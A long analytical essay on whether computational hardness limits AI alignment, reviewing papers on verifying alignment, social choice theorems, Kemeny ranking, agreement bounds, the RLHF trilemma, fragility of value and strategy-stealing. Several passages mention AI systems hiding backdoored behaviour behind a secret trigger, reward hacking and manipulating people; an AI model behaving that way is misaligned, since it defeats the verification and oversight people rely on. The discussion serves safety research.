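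Proposals for overseeing AI systems often assume that checking work is easier than doing it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that this is not true in general. For example, it is easy to write a program that stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Solutions to problems in NP can be checked efficiently because NP is defined that way, but other problems need not have this property.

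How hard it is to judge an outcome depends heavily on who chooses it. A programmer can stick to programs she understands, while a customs inspector has to deal with whatever arrives, including goods that someone packed to deceive her. An AI system wholly devoted to a value specification is in the programmer's position, because it can confine itself to outcomes it knows how to evaluate, just as it can build a town in separate strips to make planning easier. It will then miss any outcome that is excellent but too complicated to assess, and nobody knows how much value would be lost.

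A person reviewing plans from an AI system she doesn't trust is closer to the inspector. The difficulty of judging *arbitrary* plans matters to her, because the system may propose one that looks good for reasons she can't untangle. But like the inspector, she can reject any plan that the system hasn't made easy to check.

### Certifying a system instead of judging an outcome

Several papers from 2024 to 2026 prove that it is hard to verify whether an AI system is aligned or safe. Verifying a system differs from judging an outcome because an outcome is a single history of the world, while verification has to cover everything the system would do in response to every possible input. The argument about satisfying human values assumes a system devoted to them, so these results can't make the system's search for outcomes any harder. They do affect whether anyone could know that the system is devoted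 to those values.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) states that deciding whether a system is safe on every input is co-NP-complete. A single unsafe input proves that a system is unsafe and can be checked quickly, which puts the problem in co-NP. To show hardness, Yao turns a logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables.

The paper also claims that allowing a small error rate doesn't help, and argues that powerful systems must fail no more than once in a billion decisions. At 1,000 decisions a second, even that rate would mean a failure about every 11.6 days. But the theorem covers only tolerances smaller than the lowest nonzero error rate a system could have, which permit no errors at all.

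Suppose the inputs are strings of *m* bits, all equally likely. The lowest nonzero error rate is then 2⁻ᵐ, which exceeds one in a billion only when *m* is 29 or less. In that case there are at most about 537 million inputs, so a computer could test every one. For longer inputs, the theorem doesn't apply at a tolerance of one in a billion, and three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below that level.

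Yao has two answers to this kind of optimism. First, a system can hide dangerous behaviour behind a secret key, so that finding the trigger is as hard as breaking a code. Random tests would indeed miss it. Second, worst cases are what matter with advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals will seek out unusual situations and exploit them. This is a good reason to care about a system's behaviour on every input, but not a reason to think that a given system is among the hardest to verify. The theorem's worst case is over systems, and a designer who wants a certificate can avoid building one of the hardest. Yao also calls safety through machine learning logically impossible, which is a far stronger claim than a proof of co-NP-completeness could support. The check of the paper's main theorems in the proof language Lean was unfinished when the paper appeared.

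Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, puts the limits as a choice among three properties. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if it runs in polynomial time. According to Agarwal, a verifier can have any two of these but not all three:

- Exact solvers for neural networks are sound and complete, but can take exponential time.
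- Methods that calculate bounds on a network's outputs are sound and fast, but cover only a limited range of inputs.
- A program that always prints "aligned" is complete and fast, but worthless.

Part of the case rests on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues, who showed that checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem makes the problem undecidable, which means no method solves it in all cases, however long it runs. Agarwal says that only the first result applies to today's language models, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision.

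The other part, an argument from limited testing, is less convincing. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that doesn't test there can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. Any *n* tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide.

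That is correct for a verifier that can only ask questions, but one that can read the system's parameters only has to compare θ with 0.05. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system as input, and the developers of a neural network can read all of its parameters. They may not learn much from the parameters in practice, but that would be because the network is hard to analyse, which the first part of the case already covers.

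*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that ordinary neural networks always halt, so questions about their alignment are decidable, though intractable. It proposes building AI systems from components that already have the desired property, using operations that preserve it.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts this for one fixed, finite system but argues that even there the task is PSPACE-hard. A guarantee for *every* finite configuration is impossible, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. No algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next rewrite.

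Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that no single method works for all self-modifying systems. A system that adopted only changes it could prove safe could keep its certificate indefinitely. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach and says it sacrifices generality, because the system would have to reject safe improvements that it couldn't prove safe. The sacrifice is real, but its size is a practical question that the theorem doesn't address.

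Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, studies how hard it is to interpret ambiguous rules, a difficulty that a complete value specification would remove. In one example, an AI system must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy, and each term has two possible meanings. "Helpful" may mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. Doing what users ask conflicts with privacy if privacy means a ban on recording conversations. If honesty means a duty to correct misconceptions, then "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both conditions.

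With many terms, deciding whether any consistent reading exists is NP-complete, although a proposed reading is quick to check. Young infers that a system that answers complex questions of this sort quickly can't be verifying its interpretation completely. That inference holds only if the instances are hard. Three terms have only eight possible readings, and even a long rulebook might have an obvious consistent one.

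Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gathers many of these theorems to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. He grants that they are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. One of his examples is checking whether a system's behaviour over time meets a specification in a standard logic. This problem has been known since 1985 to be PSPACE-complete, the same class as judging a plan by utilitarian standards. But engineers have used such checks for decades on hardware and software that they designed with the checks in mind.

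## Values that cannot all be satisfied together

An outcome that meets every demand may exist but be too hard to find or recognise. In other cases no such outcome exists, and this can be easy to discover. The town council could meet its four original constraints (a school, a workshop and the two noise rules) only by putting a park on the middle of its three sites. If the residents add a fifth constraint, that the middle site may not be a park, no plan meets all five. A computer can confirm this in a fraction of a second by checking all 27 plans, and a faster computer would give the same answer.

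The council can still meet four of the five constraints, and 18 plans do so.

| Constraint the council gives up | Number of plans |
|---|---|
| No park in the middle | 2 |
| A school | 4 |
| A workshop | 4 |
| One of the two noise rules | 8 |

Even with more computing power, the council can't choose among these plans without a rule for trade-offs, such as the weights that a complete value specification would contain.

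So the 2015 post's first premise, that nothing can satisfy human values perfectly, is not evidence of computational hardness. Conflict can still make the problem hard when the task becomes finding the best compromise, as it does for the host with two tables. Near the satisfiability threshold, it can also be hard to tell whether the demands conflict at all.

Some philosophers deny that a correct rule for trade-offs exists. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) uses this argument against giving an AI system any fixed specification. A system could avoid weighing the values by listing the outcomes on the *Pareto frontier*, the ones that can't be improved on one value without a loss on another. If the council's five constraints had no common measure, all 18 plans would be on the frontier.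 But the system must eventually pick one, and Spizzirri says this requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision each time.

If Berlin is right, an accurate specification would record that some outcomes are neither better nor worse than others, nor equally good. Spizzirri holds that a system which chose arbitrarily between such outcomes could not be called aligned. That seems too strong, because if human values favour neither outcome, neither choice goes against them. Incomparable values would not make the search harder, and might make it easier. Any outcome that maximises a weighted sum of the values is on the frontier if every weight is above zero, so the system could use whichever weights made the search quickest.

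### When people disagree

Conflicts between people raise the same issue. Suppose three residents rank the possible uses of one vacant site:

- Ana: school, workshop, park
- Ben: workshop, park, school
- Cleo: park, school, workshop

Ana and Cleo prefer the school to the workshop, Ana and Ben prefer the workshop to the park, and Ben and Cleo prefer the park to the school. Whichever use the council picks, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative.

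The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one shared ranking, and asked for three conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the shared ranking.
- The shared order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

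Arrow showed that no rule meets all three conditions. His result is about whether such a rule exists, not how long it would take to run, and it holds even for two people and three options, when there is almost nothing to compute. A dictatorship meets the first two conditions, and running it only requires reading the dictator's ballot.

Arrow's theorem also covers only rules that start from rankings. It doesn't apply to a value specification that adds up how much each person gains from an outcome, because rankings don't record the size of those gains. Someone would have to justify comparing one person's gains with another's, but a complete specification already settles how to compare them.

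Population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, has its own impossibility theorems. If one world has ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another has ten trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, the second world has ten times the total welfare. Ranking worlds by total welfare therefore makes the second world better, which many people refuse to accept. Ranking them by average welfare avoids that result, but it implies that adding a billion people with a welfare of 90 to the first world would make it worse. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy certain sets of convictions like these.

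In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues from such impossibility theorems that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical decision support or autonomous weapons, should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He also converts the theorems into "uncertainty theorems", which give lower bounds on the uncertainty about the objective that the impossibility theorems imply.

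The computation is easy here too, since a program can find the total or average welfare in one pass through the population. The theorems instead call into question whether a complete specification exists. If human values include all the convictions on one of these lists, and none of them may ever be overridden, then no ranking of outcomes is consistent with human values. If some may be overridden, a complete specification has to include which ones, just as it has to include the council's weights.

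### A voting rule that is hard to compute

Some rules for settling disagreements do require a lot of computation. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed one in 1959. It compares each possible shared ranking with each voter's ranking and counts the pairs of options that appear in opposite orders. The shared ranking with the lowest total wins. The table below gives the totals for the three residents. The last column shows the totals if Cleo moves the school above the park.

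| Shared ranking | Disagreements | After Cleo's change |
|---|---|---|
| School, workshop, park | 4 | 3 |
| Workshop, park, school | 4 | 5 |
| Park, school, workshop | 4 | 5 |
| School, park, workshop | 5 | 4 |
| Workshop, school, park | 5 | 4 |
| Park, workshop, school | 5 | 6 |

Before Cleo's change, three rankings tie, so the rule needs a way to break ties. Suppose it picks workshop, park, school. After Cleo's change, the only winner is school, workshop, park. The school is now above the workshop in the shared ranking, although nobody has changed how they rank those two. Kemeny's rule therefore fails Arrow's second condition.

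With three options there are only six rankings to compare, but with 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the winning ranking is NP-hard, and in 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that it stays NP-hard with only four voters. With two voters the problem is easy, because either voter's own ranking wins. The three-voter case stayed open for 25 years, until *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) independently proved in July 2026 that it is also NP-hard. Peters says that an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, found his reduction, which he then spent much effort simplifying.

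Both proofs translate Max-Cut, the problem of the host with two tables, into an election. In Peters's version, each guest becomes six blocks of options, A to F. For every pair of blocks, two of the three voters prefer the one earlier in the alphabet, except that they prefer D to A, E to B and F to C. Every ranking goes against at least three of these majorities. The orders ABCDEF and DAEBFC go against exactly three, and they represent the two tables. Each quarrel becomes two further options, which add fewer disagreements if the two guests' blocks are in different orders, so the winning ranking gives the best seating.

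Madarasi proved that checking whether a proposed ranking is a winner is co-NP-complete, even with only three voters. Finding just part of a winning ranking can also be hard, since deciding whether a given option comes first in some winning ranking is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

However, the problem is easy if more than two-thirds of the voters agree about every pair of options. Each voter can side with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle like the one formed by Ana, Ben and Cleo, so those majorities can't all be larger than two-thirds. When every majority is larger than that, there are no cycles, and the majority preferences themselves form the winning ranking. Madarasi shows that this boundary is exact. With nine voters, the problem is easy when every pair splits at least 7–2, and NP-hard when every pair splits 6–3.

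Near-best rankings are also much easier to find than the best one. At least one voter's own ranking has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum, though its running time rises steeply as that percentage shrinks. Their guarantee limits the number of disagreements, which corresponds to counting the rescuer's fights rather than the pairs she separates.

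An exact answer is practical to compute when there are few options. The best order for the options at the top of the ranking doesn't depend on the order of the rest, so a program can find the best order for every small group of options and build up to larger groups. Twenty options form about a million groups, which takes about 20 million steps. Extra voters add very little work, because the program needs only the 190 head-to-head results, which it can count in one pass through the ballots, even if there are eight billion.

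This computational difficulty comes from the rule for resolving disagreement, not from disagreement alone. A specification that added up people's gains would require only one sum for each outcome. Applying Kemeny's rule to everyone's ranking of possible futures would give the AI system a far larger version of the hard problem, with too many futures for anyone to list on a ballot.

### How many messages it takes to agree

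Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, derives a different kind of limit, on how much people and AI systems must tell one another before they agree. His model has three main quantities:

- *M* is the number of objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every state of its own task a score between 0 and 1.
- *N* is the number of agents, both humans and AI systems.
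- *D* is the number of states a task can be in. For a chatbot, a state might be a prompt together with everything the system has done so far.

Each agent starts with its own partial information and its own beliefs about which state it is in. The agents send each other messages, such as their current estimates of the scores, and update their beliefs. They have agreed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

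Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can always agree after a number of messages that grows no faster than

MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

The first term covers the messages they need to make their beliefs compatible with a common starting point, and the second covers reaching agreement from there. He also proves that, in the worst case, no method can use fewer than about MN² log(1/ε) bits, up to a constant factor. For a narrower class of methods, in which each bit can shift the agents' beliefs only so far and they first establish a common starting point, the bound rises to about

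MN² (Dν + log(1/ε))

where ν measures how far apart their beliefs were to begin with. From these bounds he concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable", and he recommends agreeing on small sets of objectives instead.

The general lower bound is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because it is only proportional to the number of objectives. For one person and one AI system with 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 1%, MN² log(1/ε) is about 27,000 bits, or roughly a page of text, ignoring the unknown constant. The bound becomes exponential only if the number of objectives or agents does, for example if every possible state has its own objective, and a list of values that someone could write down would not be that long. The first version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) limited the claim to "exponentially many tasks or agents".

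The bound that includes *D* is more worrying because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of details needed to describe one, but it applies only to the narrower class of methods. The model also gives each state the same score for every agent, so the agents disagree only about the facts. Modeling a disagreement about what is good requires treating the values themselves as part of the unknown state.

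Even if human values did require an enormous number of messages, that wouldn't make them hard to satisfy. If each of the painter's million houses were assigned one of eight colours at random, she would need three million bits of instructions, but she would still only have to paint each house the colour listed for it. The rescuer with two shelters has one objective and nobody to agree with, so she needs no messages, but her search is NP-hard.

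Nayebi's main theorems describe agents with unlimited computing power, who could solve the rescuer's problem instantly. They still need to exchange messages because they can't compute what only another agent knows. An AI system with a complete value specification has already received whatever messages it needs about values. The theorems therefore concern the difficulty of writing values down and conveying them, which is assumed to have been overcome in the 2015 argument.

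Nayebi points out that his framework can also cover agreement on the best action if the objective gives that action a score of 1 and every other action 0. But computing that objective requires finding the best action, and the framework does not count the work of this search for agents with unlimited computing power.

He does count time in a second set of results, about agents with limited computing power. These agents can score any state they are given and sample from one another's beliefs, and they use the samples to simulate what a perfectly rational agent would say. In one example, the upper bound on the number of steps for two agents with a single objective and very loose tolerances has about 19 trillion digits. That bound applies to one particular method, so it doesn't rule out a faster one.

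Nayebi's lower bound for these agents comes from rare states. If two agents' beliefs differ only by a tiny amount ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to notice the difference, and ν can be small enough to make that number exponential in *D*. A judge may likewise never see a one-in-a-million disaster. Nayebi infers that "reward hacking" is inevitable when there are very many states. In reward hacking, a system scores well by exploiting gaps in its objective, which a complete value specification does not have.

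### A trilemma for training on human feedback

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim that a similar limit affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Sahoo and colleagues, no such system can have all three of these properties:

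- *representativeness*, meaning that the learned score for the system's behaviour is within ε of the average score people would give it
- *tractability*, meaning that the data and computing it needs grow only polynomially
- *robustness*, meaning that its behaviour stays acceptable with a probability of at least 1 − δ when conditions change or someone tampers with it

The trilemma paper claims that a system serving the whole world would need a number of operations exponential in the "context dimensionality", roughly the number of ways in which situations can differ. Its abstract announces a proof, but the paper contains only a statement labelled informal, followed by arguments for each pair of properties. Its limitations section calls these arguments "complexity sketches" that rely on worst cases, so the trilemma is best read as a conjecture.

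Their definitions also give some reason to doubt it. Their definition of representativeness concerns only an average, which a random sample can estimate well. If people's scores lie between 0 and 1, asking about 18,500 randomly chosen people gives the average for one fixed system to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, however large the population is. Sahoo and colleagues say global representation requires 10 million to 100 million samples. Training a system takes more data than testing one, but they don't derive the larger figure. They argue more convincingly that companies collect judgments from small groups of similar people, which is a problem with whom the companies choose to ask.

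An average score can also hide a system's failure to serve a minority. If a system is perfect for 90% of people and useless for the other 10%, its average score is 0.9, and a reward model that predicts 0.9 counts as perfectly representative.

They begin with an example in which annotators in San Francisco find a blunt answer helpful and annotators in Tokyo find the same answer harmful. No single answer suits both groups, and no amount of computing would produce one. But a system that has information about who is asking can give the first group a blunt answer and the second a polite one, whereas the council can put only one thing on its middle site.

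## How much must be satisfied, and which goals hardness hinders

If no AI system could find the best outcome for human values, how much people lost would depend on what AI systems found instead and on how quickly value falls as outcomes get further from the best. People would lose little if many outcomes were almost as good as the best and a system found one of them, but they could lose most of the value if even outcomes close to the best were much worse.

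### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually decide what would be acceptable, consider options one at a time and take the first that qualifies, rather than look for the best one. He called this *satisficing*. Someone selling a house might set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out what every possible buyer would pay. The seller can raise that price if good offers come in quickly, or lower it if none come.

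Satisficing can greatly reduce computation. If one outcome in a thousand is good enough, a system that examines outcomes at random needs about a thousand tries on average, however many outcomes there are. If only one in 10³⁰ is good enough, random search is impractical, and the system needs a method that exploits structure in the problem.

A system with a complete value specification can compare the score of the outcome it has with a target score, but it still lacks information about how common high scores are.

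### Near-best futures as a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that few futures come close to the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of that best future, and "near-best", or a eutopia, if it has at least 90%. They set the value of extinction at zero and measure value by gambles, so a future has half the value of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction.

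Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, living in peace and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They argue that even this might fall far short of the best possible future. It might be too small, since a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable. Its inhabitants might own digital minds that deserve rights. They might also misunderstand wellbeing. If only conscious experience matters, their world of friendship and achievement uses resources that could have produced more bliss. But a world of blissful machines would lack most of what is valuable if friendship and achievement matter in themselves.

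Most of these are mistakes about what is good, which a complete value specification rules out. But the part of the argument about how different values combine also applies to an AI system's search. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, so that doing badly on one ruins the whole. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. If we take 0.48 as the best feasible value, about one future in 65 is mostly great. If value were the *average* of the five factors, about 69% of futures would be mostly great by the same test.

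These figures describe futures drawn at random, and Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise assume that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. The sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), argues that it doesn't follow that great futures are unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for those few. The painter with a list of a million house colours can also hit a narrow target easily, because she can paint each house separately. An AI system could find the best future just as easily if it could improve each of the five factors without affecting the others.

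### Adding values and multiplying them

How much a shortfall matters also depends on how the values are combined. Suppose an outcome achieves each of ten values to some degree between 0 and 100%. The table compares three ways of combining the ten results. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product.

| Outcome | Average | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
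| All ten at 90% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A system that achieves 90% of the maximum on each of ten values achieves 90% overall if the values add, but only about 35% if they multiply. To reach 90% overall when they multiply, it needs almost 99% on each. An approximation guarantee for the average therefore gives no guarantee for the product, because a method that always achieves 90% of the best average could still leave one value at zero, which makes the product zero.

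The product and the geometric mean rank all outcomes in the same order, so they have the same best outcome, and it is equally hard to find. They differ only in how much worse the other outcomes are. People's choices between gambles can show which of the two fits human values better. If the product is right, a 36% chance of perfection, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of all ten values at 90%. If the geometric mean is right, the chance of perfection would have to be above 90%. Many people would refuse the first gamble, which suggests that the product penalizes shortfalls too heavily. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, since it implies preferring a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were guaranteed.

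*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the product model leaves out futures with negative value. A future full of suffering could be worse than extinction, but multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result. The review also notes that under this model, with hundreds of factors, an average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one.

A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out that today's world, even with all its harms removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. A future could score close to zero on this scale and still be far better than anything people have known. If an AI system found a future like that instead of the best one, people would have missed an opportunity but not suffered a disaster.

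### Resources and the cost of falling short

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a *linear* view, on which a civilisation that uses twice the resources can produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, which makes the target narrower still.

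However, the linear view may make the *search* easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that each region of space and time then contributes its value separately, so the best future consists of as many copies as possible of the most valuable arrangement. An AI system would need to find that arrangement only once. The search might still be hard, especially if the arrangement were as large as a planet, but its difficulty wouldn't grow with the number of galaxies. This shortcut doesn't work if variety matters in itself, because copies would then be worth less than the original.

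On a *bounded* view, value approaches a ceiling as good things accumulate. If the ceiling is low enough for humanity to get near it, a system can make up for inefficient plans by using more resources. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a view is forgiving only if good and bad things cancel out before the ceiling applies. If they have separate limits, a single star system's worth of bad things could halve the value of a civilisation spread across all the reachable stars. A search that fell slightly short would then lose little value by missing some good things, but a lot by letting in some bad ones.

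### Searching badly and searching for the wrong thing

People who worry about imperfect outcomes often refer to the *fragility of value*, a thesis that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2009. He argued that human values have several parts, some of which are so important that losing just one would make the future worthless. In his best-known example, a mind with every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, might give itself that feeling forever without learning anything.

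In both examples, the mind finds what it was looking for, but the specification is wrong. More computing power makes the outcome worse because it lets the mind pursue the wrong goal more thoroughly.

By contrast, a complete and correct specification includes novelty, so a system that has one gives the endlessly repeated experience a low score and rejects it as soon as it finds anything better. As long as the system scores outcomes correctly and keeps the best one it has found, further searching can't leave it with a worse one. If one of the options it scores is to let things go on as they are, an incomplete search can't lead it to choose anything worse than that. A system with the wrong specification lacks this protection, so the fragility of value remains a danger for it.

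The protection depends on correct scoring, which may itself take too much computation. Suppose a system must rely on quick estimates to choose among a million plans that are in fact equally good. If the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve, the plan with the highest estimate will typically be overrated by nearly five standard deviations. Because the plans are equally good, the errors alone determine which one the system chooses. If some kinds of plan are systematically overrated, a longer search will find more of them, much as it would if the specification were wrong. Hardness can therefore cause the trouble that fragility arguments describe, but it does so by making outcomes hard to judge.

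It is also uncertain how fragile human values are. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is "extremal Goodhart". According to this argument, a slightly wrong measure of value may agree well with the true one among familiar options, but the agreement fails when a powerful system searches a much larger space. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure may be no better than a random one. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, and says it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement fails.

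He also reports the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific kinds of small difference. They remove a whole value. This corresponds to the last row in the table of toy functions, where both the product and the geometric mean fall to zero. The boredom example therefore gives some reason to think that values don't simply add up. But it doesn't show what happens when novelty falls from 100% to 90%, or whether human values behave more like the product or the geometric mean.

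Carlsmith also doubts the argument because it would apply to people too. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of blissful experiences that had no contact with reality. If a small difference in values is enough to make one person's ideal future worthless to another, most people should fear one another's ideals as much as an AI system's. Even falling in love or reading a book might change someone's values slightly and so make them a threat to their earlier self. Carlsmith thinks that many people would produce futures far better than a universe of paperclips. If he is right, either their values agree more closely on reflection than they seem to, or a future can still be valuable to someone whose values differ slightly from those that shaped it.

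### Would hardness also limit dangerous systems?

A commenter in the 2015 discussion gave reasons to think computational hardness might be good news. If human desires are infeasible to predict, the commenter argued, an AI system can't be very effective at manipulating people. The commenter thought it would take an unusually "malicious universe" for such a system to be possible and to manipulate people efficiently while people still couldn't write down constraints they would be happy with. Another participant replied that the post was about satisfying the constraints, not writing them down.

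The reply is right about the post, but the argument about manipulation also has a problem. Deceiving someone doesn't require a full account of what they want. A fraudster who knows only that a man is worried about his daughter can pretend to be calling from a hospital. The fraudster needs only one story that works on one person, and can try it on thousands. A system meant to serve all those people has to reconcile their interests, which could be hard even if each person's desires were easy to predict.

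The second argument is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs a better system, which then designs a better one. A commenter pointed out that this would involve NP-hard problems such as circuit design and memory management, so progress might be slow if P differs from NP. The commenter saw two weaknesses in this argument: an exponential method might be fast enough at every size that matters, and a near-best design might be easy to find even if the best one isn't. They thought the Unique Games Conjecture dealt well with the second weakness, because it implies that simple methods already give the best possible guarantees for many problems. If the argument holds, there is less reason to worry about the values of a runaway AI system.

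But those limits apply to methods guaranteed to work on every instance. A system can improve itself using any method that happens to find a design better than its current one. Conversely, the commenter argued that self-improvement might soon stop even if P equalled NP, because a fast search can't find better designs if none exist.

### Why hard problems may still allow large advantages

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* examines the general argument that most important tasks are computationally hard, so even a much more capable system can solve only slightly larger problems than people can. On this argument, the rewards for solving them are only slightly greater, and the long-term effects are small. Branwen uses an example from the writer Ramez Naam. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A designer twice as capable as the team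 that built it could then produce a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% as intelligent as the designer, so each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

Branwen replies that every step is doubtful. A system can often accept an answer that is slightly worse than the best. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. A system can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that sees poorly follows barcodes on the floor. Branwen quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, if their imperfect rules of thumb were better than ours.

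Branwen adds that a system with faster hardware or better code can solve larger problems even if it faces the same theoretical limits. How much larger depends on the problem. A thousand times more computing power raises the manageable size about 32-fold if the number of steps grows as *n*², but helps very little if the number of steps doubles with each extra item, as it did at the salad bar. In the second case, approximating the answer or exploiting special structure helps much more than speed.

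Small advantages can also have large effects when they accumulate. A trader with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 equal, independent bets.

*10 quick takes about AGI* likewise holds that complexity theory is of no practical use for understanding the limits of AI systems, but this goes too far. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Branwen's essay, *Complexity No Bar to AI*, argued that complexity is still a decent guide to practical difficulty, especially for typical cases and approximate answers rather than worst cases and exact ones. The commenter also observed that if complexity ruled out general intelligence, humans wouldn't have it.

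Branwen's reply also supports the hopeful side of the 2015 argument. If a dangerous system can get around NP-hardness through approximation, special structure and changes to the problem, a system that pursues human values can use them too. Anyone who argues that hardness stops only the system pursuing human values has to show that its goal is harder to pursue than the dangerous system's.

### Competition from systems with easier goals

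Computational hardness may hinder systems that pursue human values more than systems with easier goals. A system that maximizes paperclips doesn't have to reconcile one person's wish for quiet with another's wish for music. If the two kinds of system competed, those with easier goals might gain control of more resources.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considered whether good values would lose influence in this sort of competition. If AI systems with other goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, he says, we might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would end up serving human purposes. He credits the argument to Jessica Taylor. Suppose the humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and no worse than the AI at gaining influence. No group's prospects then differ from the AI's, so all 100 parties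 can expect equal shares, and 99 of those shares belong to humans. The assumption is named for the idea that the humans can copy, or "steal", whatever strategy works for the AI.

The argument works only if the groups can compete as effectively as the AI whatever their goals. This may be roughly true early in the competition. Almost any ambitious goal requires energy, factories and computers, and a paperclip maker faces the same NP-hard problems of scheduling and chip design as everyone else. A group with demanding values can build up its resources in the same way and work out how best to use them later.

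But the symmetry fails if the group has to do some of the demanding work while it is still competing. Suppose the rival's resources grow by 10% a year, while the humans' grow by 9% because they spend more on deciding what would serve people. After a century, the humans still have about 97.5% of the total, but the rival catches up after about 500 years.

Part of this disadvantage is unrelated to computational complexity. People have to eat and stay safe during the competition, and a rival that cares only about paperclips can ignore those needs. Feeding people uses resources even when it is easy to work out how.

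Hardness adds to the disadvantage when an important decision can't wait. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the first settlers of space might claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever be able to reach. A paperclip maker could quickly decide what to do with a new galaxy. A group that cared about fairness, variety and the interests of future people might need much longer to choose a plan. It would have to either act on a rough plan or risk losing the galaxy to its rival.
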